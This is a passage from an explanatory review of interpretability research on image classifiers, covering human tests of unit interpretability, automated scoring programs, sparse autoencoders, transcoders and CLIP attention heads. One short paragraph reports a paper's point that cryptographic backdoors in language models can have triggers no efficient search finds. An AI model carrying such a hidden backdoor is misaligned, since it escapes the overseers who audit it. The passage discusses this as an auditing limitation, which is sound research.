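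People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret scored slightly higher than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, these comparisons can rule out only large differences.

### Nine networks compared

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to find out whether networks become easier to understand as they grow. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more units, so it has less need to store several features in a single unit. Another is that networks trained on more pictures make decisions that are more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognise.

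| What varied | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Depth, width and connections | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Building blocks | ConvNeXt-B (convolutions), ViT-B (attention) |
| Training pictures | ResNet-50 and ViT-B with 1 million ImageNet pictures, and CLIP versions of both with 400 million pictures |
| Resistance to small, deliberate changes to the input | ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50 |

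The researchers chose 84 units from each network, each time drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it. In the transformers, they drew units only from the small dense networks that process each token separately. At least 63 crowd workers per network completed 40 trials each, so 30 people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

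With photographs as references, judges scored about 80 per cent on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and the transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network in the comparison. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent and was unrelated to how well people understood their units. More training data didn't raise the average score either. In the two CLIP networks, judges scored higher on later layers than on early ones. This trend was much weaker in networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

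Judges did worse with synthetic images than with photographs for all seven convolutional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images for the transformers because there was no generally accepted method for making them. With synthetic images, the judges' scores tended to fall as the network's classification accuracy rose, although they were clearly higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one.

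The study could detect only fairly large effects. Zimmermann and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they chose the number of units to detect a difference of that size. They could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. The newest design they tested, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022. They couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, because its weights weren't public.

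### Less extreme pictures

The standard task uses the easiest pictures available. From about 1.28 million pictures, Zimmermann and colleagues set aside the 180 that activated a unit most strongly as possible references and used the next 20 as the "strong" test pictures.

They repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with strongly activating test pictures from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations, and weakly activating ones that were correspondingly less extreme. Even at the 99th percentile, where about 12,800 pictures activate the unit more strongly, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. Units that scored high in the easy version didn't reliably score high in the harder ones.

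We would expect this drop if people learn only the top of a unit's activation range. The unit in the earlier example responds most to 50 school buses and less strongly to 2,000 other yellow things. In the easy task, the strong test picture shows a bus, so the idea "school bus" always leads to the right answer. When the strong test picture instead comes from the 99th percentile of 50,000 pictures, it shows a lemon or another yellow thing, but all nine reference pictures still show buses.

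Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task is fair because the activations they plotted form a single smooth hump, which suggests that the test pictures and the references reflect the same kind of behaviour. But a unit's responses to buses and to yellow things could overlap enough to form one hump. Either way, the people who scored 80 per cent had understood much less about the units than their score suggests.

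### Right answers by elimination

Three of the participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said that the weak reference pictures had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right picture. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If the weak pictures show corn and one of the two test pictures also shows corn, a participant can infer that the other is the answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

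To measure this effect, they kept the weak pictures but replaced the strong ones with pictures from the exact middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on the transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
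| Accuracy without informative strong pictures | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the new baseline from the old score and conclude that the ranking reverses, with the transformer now ahead, but this conclusion depends on the method of correction. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, ResNet-50 could score at most 40 points above its baseline, while the transformer could score 46.4 above its own. The last row of the table divides each difference by this maximum, the usual correction for guessing, and the two networks are then almost level. The control experiment therefore casts doubt on small differences between networks, but it is consistent with the main finding of 2023 that newer designs are about as hard to understand as older ones.

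### Replacing the judges with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A program that predicted people's answers would make such tests practical.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used LPIPS to predict the human answers. LPIPS measures how similar two pictures look, based on how another network responds to them. Their program finds each test picture's closest match among the nine strong reference pictures, then picks the test picture with the closer match. In the early layers of ResNet-50, agreement with the human answers reached 0.71, measured by the area under the ROC curve (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). Agreement was lower in later layers.

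The other analyses used a simpler index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most strongly. By this index, directions found by k-means clustering were easier to interpret than single units. This comparison used an early layer of a different ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, and no human judges tested the directions. The advantage also appeared in untrained networks, so it doesn't show that the directions represent anything the network has learned.

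A later program came much closer to human answers. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgments of which pictures look alike. For a strong test picture $q^+$, a weak one $q^-$, and the strong and weak reference sets $E^+$ and $E^-$, the program computes

$$\Delta=\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]-\big[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

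where $s$ is the average similarity between a picture and a set. If the strong test picture has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weak one has 0.4 and 0.5, then $\Delta$ is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A positive value means that the program chooses correctly, and a larger value gives the choice a higher probability. A unit's score is the average probability of a correct choice over 20 trials.

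Across the units from the 2023 study, the correlation between these scores and human accuracy was 0.80. With only 30 judges per unit, chance variation would limit even a perfect program to about 0.82. The program also selected the 42 untested units it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest in each of two networks. In a test with 236 new participants, the predicted easy units were easier than random units, and the predicted hard units were harder.

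The program matches pictures by appearance, without any other information about the unit and without identifying what the unit detects, yet it predicted human scores almost as well as the data allow. People may well solve the task in the same way, without arriving at a concept such as "wheels" that they could apply elsewhere. The program also compares the test pictures with the weak references, so it can benefit from elimination just as people do.

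With the program, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. This trend is modest, since accuracy accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in scores and the averages span only about 0.11. The nine networks tested in 2023 were too few to show it. Much of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units.

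Units in wider layers scored higher on average, as expected if extra units reduce superposition. As one ResNet-50 trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above chance, apparently because many random units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that the pictures that strongly activate a unit look alike, which can happen without any learning.

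*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also checks computed measures of interpretability against human judgments and reports that the measures often did better than the participants. Such measures can be useful for ranking units, but a measure that outperforms people overstates how well people would understand those units.

### Single units and newer networks

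All of these scores depend on the assumption that the unit is the thing to be understood, which Zimmermann and colleagues state in the 2023 study. A low score may mean only that a layer's features don't line up with its units, as in the two-unit layer that stores stripes, water and wheels. Colin and colleagues report from an earlier experiment on convolutional networks that testing units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

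For this reason, they tested sparse-autoencoder features instead of units in their 2026 study. They found the features of four newer transformers, including DINOv3, harder to understand than those of an ordinary supervised transformer of the same size. They also asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new picture, rather than choose between two pictures, so people could not answer by eliminating the wrong one.

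More demanding tests take longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants rated the activation of individual patches as low, medium or high, both in random pictures and in strongly activating ones. They needed 25 minutes on average for two features.

### From a unit to the classifier's answer

A person can predict a unit's activation perfectly without learning anything about a classification. For example, the water unit had no effect on the class score, but people would predict its activation in the two-picture test as easily as the wheel unit's. Zimmermann and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a related experiment from 2021 in which people predicted how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation. That experiment changed the input, but people still predicted only the activation of one unit.

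*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to the classifier's answer because it used units from the output layer, where each unit is a class score. In data from 174 people, participants chose the right picture more often with synthetic images from a newer method called MACO than with images from the older method. The older images gave no significant advantage over the control condition. The transformer was significantly harder to predict than ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

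A participant who chooses correctly here hasn't predicted how the classifier will label either picture. The participant judges which of two pictures scores higher for one class, but the classifier labels each picture with the highest-scoring of 1,000 classes. Suppose picture A scores 5 for "tench" and 7 for "goldfish", and picture B scores 3 for "tench" and less for everything else. A is the right choice for the "tench" unit, but the classifier labels A a goldfish and B a tench.

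*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two measures that would address this gap. The first is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour on new examples:

$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

The other replaces "correct prediction" with "error fixed" to measure whether the explanation helps people repair the model. Neither Borowski and colleagues' experiments nor the comparison of nine networks measured these quantities for a classifier's decisions. However, Borowski and colleagues did review experiments on all types of explanations of final decisions, for text and tables as well as pictures. Studies that found a benefit only slightly outnumbered those with unclear or negative results.

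The closest evidence for activations comes from the tests with planted causes. TCAV together with a warning led people to reject a faulty dog classifier, but they were deciding whether to use it, not predicting its answers. Carter and colleagues did predict specific errors from their activation map, but they were experts using their own tool. An experiment could test whether the map helps ordinary users predict or correct such errors by giving one group the map and a control group only the photographs.

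## Sparse autoencoders on current vision models

Because single units are often the wrong thing to study in a transformer, many researchers train sparse autoencoders and try to name the learned features instead. This helps only if the features are easier to understand than the units and the classifier depends on those features.

### What changes in a transformer

Engineers now often build an image classifier by adding a small linear layer to a general-purpose encoder. The encoder is a transformer that turns pictures into vectors, and the linear layer turns those vectors into class scores. The encoder DINOv3 came with a trained ImageNet layer only for its largest version, which has seven billion parameters. *CanViT* (2026) trained such layers for five smaller versions, using stored activations and leaving the encoders unchanged. Recent interpretability studies also use DINOv3's predecessor,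 DINOv2, and two encoders trained on pictures paired with text, CLIP and SigLIP, though these are not necessarily the most accurate. General-purpose encoders serve many tasks, so a description of their activations will include much that a particular classifier's final layer doesn't use.

Features in the residual stream do not necessarily align with its individual components, whereas an activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared the residual stream with the hidden units by training linear classifiers on activations from the last layer of a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Average accuracy over 18 datasets was 66.0 per cent for the residual stream, 64.3 per cent for the hidden units before the activation function, and 68.2 per cent after it. The function does not change the number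 of units, so the gain of about four points must come from the function itself. An explanation of "the last layer" therefore depends on which activations a researcher records.

Outlier patches can also distort averages over patches. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues described a few patches in vision transformers with far larger activations than the rest. If a component has the value 1 at 195 patches and 100 at one patch, its average is about 1.5, and that one patch contributes about a third of the total. A ranking of pictures by this average could mostly reflect the size of the outlier.

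Attention also lets a patch's activations describe something elsewhere in the picture. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, passed patch vectors from three encoders into a language model whose sparse features already had names. When a strongly active feature matched an object in the picture, such as a cat, they checked whether the patch that activated it most was inside the box around that object. It was in 92.7 per cent of cases for DINOv2, 70.2 per cent for I-JEPA (which learned by predicting parts of a picture from the rest) and only 20.1 per cent for CLIP.

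Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which matches whole pictures with captions and does little to preserve local detail. The language model also affects the score, which rose when a larger one was used. Even so, a map of the patches where a CLIP feature is active can be a poor guide to what the feature means.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a strength for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations as a sum of learned directions:

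$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_k z_k\,d_k+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, and $d_k$ is its direction, which has length one. There are usually many more features than units. The vision model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder learns to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

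Suppose a layer has two units and stores four features along the directions in the table. A picture contains stripes at strength 2 and wheels at strength 1, so its activations are 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). An autoencoder that has learned the right directions, with both constants at zero, recovers the two features:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum for (2, 1) | Strength after ReLU | Decoder adds |
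|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Wheels | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Fur | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Water | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The decoder's contributions add up to (2, 1), so the error is zero.

Other directions can rebuild the activations equally well. If the autoencoder used the two units as features, it would also reproduce (2, 1) exactly, with the same total strength of 3. But a picture with only stripes has activations (0.6, 0.8), which the autoencoder can rebuild with one feature of strength 1 if it uses the stripes direction. If it uses the units, it needs two features with a total strength of 1.4. Over many such pictures, the penalty favours the stripes direction.

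But if stripes and wheels always appeared together in the same proportion, a single feature along (2, 1) would need a strength of only 2.24 instead of 3, and the autoencoder would merge two properties that the layer stores separately. The features it learns therefore depend on which properties occur together in its training pictures.

The penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. With $\lambda=0.1$, lowering both strengths in the example by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.01. Some designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks the direction that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

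### Good reconstruction and weak explanations

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested how well such features in vision models can be explained. They trained 27 autoencoders on patch activations, one for each combination of autoencoder type (ReLU, TopK or matching pursuit), vision model (DINOv2, SigLIP or an ordinary ViT) and set of photographs (the birds of CUB-200, 100 ImageNet classes or the objects of Caltech 101). Each autoencoder had 12,288 features.

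To score the features, they adapted a method from research on language models. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and used a captioning model to describe each cell. For each feature, the language model Gemma received the captions and activations for five strongly activating pictures and proposed what the feature responds to. Gemma then received only the captions for ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random, and used its proposal to predict the feature's activation in every cell. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

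Chiaburu and colleagues scored up to 200 features per autoencoder. These are averages over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active per patch | Variation reproduced ($R^2$) | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 |

All three types of autoencoder reproduced the activations well, but their explanation scores were low. Average scores for the 27 autoencoders ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and matching pursuit with DINOv2 on ImageNet pictures scored highest. An autoencoder can apparently preserve nearly all the information in a layer without making the layer much easier to explain.

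However, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders were hardly sparse. For each vector of 384 or 768 numbers, a ReLU autoencoder produced about 6,100 non-zero numbers, half of the 12,288 features, and a TopK autoencoder produced about 2,500. Only matching pursuit, with about 100 active features per patch, gave the short list a sparse autoencoder is meant to produce. It also had the highest average score, so the low scores of the other two types may partly reflect their settings.

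For DINOv2 and the bird photographs, Chiaburu and colleagues also scored the components of the encoder's own vectors. In the last layer, the components averaged 0.28, against 0.35 for the features of a ReLU autoencoder. The scoring may exaggerate this modest advantage because it sets negative activations to zero. That discards information from the raw components but doesn't affect the ReLU features, which are never negative. In the three earlier layers they tested, most components had no usable score, so those comparisons are less reliable.

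A low score doesn't always mean that a feature is hard to understand. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that captions discard visual information, and that errors by the captioning model or the language model can lower the score. For one feature, Gemma generated the explanation "green vegetation", which scored 0.76. But one of the cells Gemma was given, captioned as blue sky with clouds, had an activation of 6 out of 10, while a cell captioned as grass had only 5. Either the caption was wrong or the feature responds to something the explanation leaves out. The captions do contain relevant information, since randomly shuffling them in one setting reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero.

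They also compared the automatic scores with the patch ratings from their 25-minute survey, which covered two matching-pursuit features, one for branches and one for water. Sixteen participants gave usable explanations of these features. Across 14 pictures, the correlation between people's scores and Gemma's was 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very close. Gemma predicted both features better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Most participants named both concepts correctly, so the survey doesn't show whether Gemma and people agree about features that are hard to name.

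### Measures that disagree

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) distinguishes structural measures, such as reconstruction error, from functional ones, which researchers have to adapt to visual concepts. It adds that artificial scenes can supply a known answer but lack the visual richness of photographs.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across their autoencoders. If the measures all reflected how understandable the features are, they should correlate with each other. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of those was in the expected direction. For example, sparser autoencoders tended to contain more similar directions, although in theory they should have both few active features and directions that hardly overlap. The similarity measure uses only the most similar pair of directions out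 of about 75 million, so two near-duplicates are enough to give a bad result.

One of the seven is the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It measures whether the pictures that activate a feature look alike to another vision model. Chiaburu and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}a_{ik}\,a_{jk}\,s_{ij}$$

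where $a_{ik}$ is the activation of feature $k$ for picture $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two pictures, and $n$ is the number of pictures. Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the highest explanation scores but the lowest monosemanticity scores, with an average of 0.006 against 0.040 for the ReLU type.

Much of this conflict could come from the formula, which divides by the number of all pairs, including pairs in which the feature is inactive. In this form, the score penalises rare features even when they have a single clear meaning. For example, a feature that is fully active for ten identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive for the rest scores 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A feature that is fully active for all 1,000 pictures, with an average similarity of 0.3, scores 0.3.

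Pach and colleagues have stronger evidence for their position than these numbers alone, because they validated the score in an experiment with people, which few studies of vision autoencoders have done. Chiaburu and colleagues report that Pach and colleagues' autoencoders scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6, while their own scored 0.0004 to 0.106. Pach and colleagues used one vector per picture instead of one per patch, so the gap may partly reflect how often a feature is active for a picture, and it is not good evidence that patch features are less understandable.

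### Autoencoders with random parts

An autoencoder that learned very little should score badly on any useful measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, by keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values while the rest learns as usual. One version fixes the decoder directions and another fixes the encoder weights. A third lets the decoder directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

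| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The conclusion seems right, but the version with partly movable directions is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore learn a great deal. The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test, and Korznikov and colleagues describe these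 as competitive too.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 active features from a set of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types reproduced about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features.

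In a more realistic test, some features were much rarer than others. All four types now reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the other types found 7 to 9 per cent. They found mainly the most common ones. This is worrying for anyone looking for a shortcut in a classifier, because a shortcut such as a hospital tag may appear in only a small share of the pictures.

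TopK's success also suggests that its poor explanation scores in vision models were related to the choice of $k$. Korznikov and colleagues let it use 20 of 3,200 features at a time (0.6 per cent), which matched the data, while Chiaburu and colleagues let it use 20 per cent.

None of this shows how well partly random autoencoders would score on a vision model. There is some reason for concern, because Klindt and colleagues found that clustered directions scored better than single units even in an untrained image classifier. The control would be easy to repeat on DINOv3 or CLIP, and anyone who reports high scores for vision features should include it.

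### Suppressing a feature or blurring its patch

A feature that is easy to name may still have little effect on a classification. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the last grid of activations and chose eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows.

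For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most. One intervention blurred the image around the patch, and another set the feature to zero before computing the class scores from the reconstructed activations.

| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
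| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero at its strongest position | 0.01 | 0% |

The contrast was largest for a feature that responds mainly to flap track fairings, the streamlined covers beneath an aircraft's wing. Blurring around its patches changed 54 per cent of the predictions, but setting the feature to zero everywhere lowered the correct class's score by only 0.012.

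So the feature pointed to an important part of the picture, but the classifier did not depend on that feature alone. Blurring also removes much more than suppression does. The blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions in the grid and disturbs every feature there, while suppression removes one feature. Suppressing the feature at a single position has an even smaller effect because the network averages the grid before computing the scores.

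Sharma suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over several features, much as two snow units could each support "ski resort". The list of features gives this some support, since it includes one feature for the windows of business jets and another for the windows of airliners. An autoencoder can therefore divide what a person would call one concept, and suppressing a group of related features would better test whether the classifier needs that concept. The zeros in the table come from eight hand-picked features in one convolutional network, so they can't show how often a single sparse feature is decisive in general.

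### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

Two sparse features can be active at the same patches of the same photographs and still mean different things. One might encode whether a bird has spots, and the other how densely the spots are packed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, separate such features by changing one of them and turning the edited activations back into a picture. For a patch with activations $h$, the edited version is

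$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

A value of $\gamma=0$ removes the feature and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. The method adds the change to the original activations instead of using the autoencoder's full reconstruction, which keeps most of the reconstruction error out of the result. A decoder trained to generate images from patch activations then shows how the change affects the picture. In one example, the photographs that activated a feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which supports the colour interpretation.

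To test whether the decoded pictures help, they had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Each test covered 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs per feature. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence given to the language model | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description of the feature | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
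| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of photograph and decoded pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Across four datasets and two encoders, adding decoded pictures to both kinds of photograph raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other, ImageNet with DINOv3. Adding weakly activating photographs to the strongly activating ones helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Decoded pictures therefore seem useful alongside ordinary photographs when visual properties overlap, but not as a replacement for them. Because the judge was a language model, the experiment doesn't show whether people would benefit as much.

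The edits were not very reliable. When Gu and colleagues changed a single patch feature, it moved in the intended direction 64.4 per cent of the time. Features of the class token, whose final state a ViT uses to compute class scores, moved as intended 87.0 per cent of the time. The decoder can't draw a picture from the class token, so the researchers steered these features indirectly, by changing a combination of patch features that influence them. The combined edits had a larger useful range than edits along a plain gradient, which soon distorted the whole picture. The measurements cover only the features and the decoded pictures, so they don't show whether the same edits would change a class prediction.

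Systems that describe pictures in words provide better evidence that sparse features can control a model. Kravets and colleagues trained the link between a vision encoder and a language model so that the language model's existing sparse features would also fit the picture. They could then subtract the direction for "dog" from chosen patches, or add the direction for "cat", and check how the system described the picture. They report that their method was 35 per cent better at removing objects and 47 per cent better at replacing them than the best methods that used only vision features. They also credit Pach and colleagues with showing that directions from a sparse autoencoder disturb the rest of a scene less than the difference between average activations does.

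These results are the strongest evidence for sparse autoencoders, because the change in output confirms that the directions have an effect. But they come from a system that generates text, not an image classifier, and only removing a concept at its natural strength would show how much the system relied on it in the original picture.

### Cross-layer transcoders as a rival

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder is a sparse network that approximates part of that computation. It converts the input to the small dense network in a transformer block into sparse features and uses them to predict the dense network's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one block also help predict the outputs of all later blocks.

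Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on two versions of CLIP. They predict the output of block $j$ as

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W_{i\to j}$$

where $z_i$ holds the sparse features of block $i$ and $W_{i\to j}$ holds the weights that link those features to block $j$. Because this is a plain sum, anyone can see how much each earlier block contributed to the prediction.

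The transcoders reproduced between 85 and 95 per cent of the variation in the outputs, averaged over the blocks. Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the real outputs with the transcoders' predictions and measured CLIP's accuracy. This is a more demanding test than reconstruction alone, because an error in one block affects the input to the next. Before any replacement, the CLIP model with fewer tokens had an accuracy of 80.4 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes.

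| Blocks replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The class token is only one of 50 tokens in this model, so replacing its outputs leaves most of the computation unchanged. When the cross-layer transcoder replaced every output, accuracy fell by more than 11 points. Ordinary transcoders, which work within a single block, were slightly more accurate in this hardest case, at 70.1 per cent. The advantage of the cross-layer version is therefore that it describes how blocks contribute to one another.

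In that account, most of the prediction for patch tokens came from the block's own features, while the prediction for the class token came from blocks throughout the network. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the account by ranking the blocks by their contribution to the last output for each picture. On the ImageNet classes, removing the top block's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, while keeping only the top four contributions left it at 80.6 per cent. On two other datasets, removing the top contribution lowered accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. A comparison with randomly chosen blocks would show how much of each drop is due to the ranking.

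So far, the method explains predictions in terms of blocks, and Chatzoudis and colleagues leave the search for concepts among the features to future work. The transcoders also replace only the small dense networks, not attention, so they can show that an early block contributed to the class token's final state, but not how information about a wheel reached that token from the patch containing the wheel.

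## Comparisons with reading the weights

Transcoders, like most of the methods so far, start from recorded activations and so depend on the probe dataset. Researchers who work from weights object that this can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a unit responds only to a small yellow sticker and adds 20 points to the score for "speed limit". If one photograph in a million shows such a sticker, a probe dataset of 50,000 photographs has a 95 per cent chance of containing none. The unit's column in the activation table would then hold only zeros, and a researcher would probably dismiss the unit as unused. A researcher reading the weights could still find its large weight to "speed limit".

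Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) object in *Weight Oracles* that recording activations exposes a backdoor only if somebody supplies the trigger. They cite cryptographic backdoors in language models whose triggers no efficient search can find. The weights must contain such a backdoor, but it may be just as hard to find there.

CLIP's attention heads allow a fairly direct comparison, because researchers have described the same heads from their activations and from their weights.

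### Describing a head from its outputs

Because every layer of CLIP's vision transformer adds to the residual stream, the class token's final vector is a sum, apart from a normalisation step:

$$x_{\text{final}}=x_0+\sum_{l}\Big(\sum_h o_{l,h}+m_l\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $o_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds, and $m_l$ is what the small dense network in layer $l$ adds. A last matrix maps the final vector into the space CLIP uses for both images and text. The same matrix can map each head's contribution separately, so that each contribution can be compared with phrases.

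Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to build TextSpan. They run a large set of pictures, such as ImageNet, through CLIP and record each head's contribution for every picture. They also compute CLIP's vectors for 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, TextSpan picks the description whose direction is the one along which the contributions vary most from picture to picture. It then removes that direction from the contributions and repeats the process on what is left, producing a ranked list of descriptions that together span much of the head's output.

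For one head in a late layer, the list includes "Image with five subjects", "Image with a pair of subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so the head seems to respond to how many people a picture shows. Another head's list includes "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K" and "An image of a Preschool Teacher", which have no obvious theme. As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues picked three heads at random and retrieved the ImageNet pictures whose contributions best matched each phrase. The pictures usually fitted the top phrase.

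TextSpan ranks phrases by variance, so it favours features that are common in the probe pictures. If a head writes "snow" at strength 1 for half the pictures and 0 for the rest, the variance is 0.25. If it writes "sticker" at the same strength for only five pictures in 50,000, the variance is 0.0001, and "sticker" will rarely appear on the list.

The method also depends on CLIP's shared space. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the idea to other vision transformers by learning a linear map from their components into that space.

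### Describing a head from its weights

When an attention head passes information between tokens, it transforms that information with a fixed matrix, the product of the head's value and output weights:

$$o=\sum_j \alpha_j\,x_j\,W_{VO}$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector, and the attention weight $\alpha_j$ depends on the picture, while $W_{VO}$ does not. Gentile and colleagues analyse only $W_{VO}$. Their method, SITH, first applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

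$$W_{VO}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

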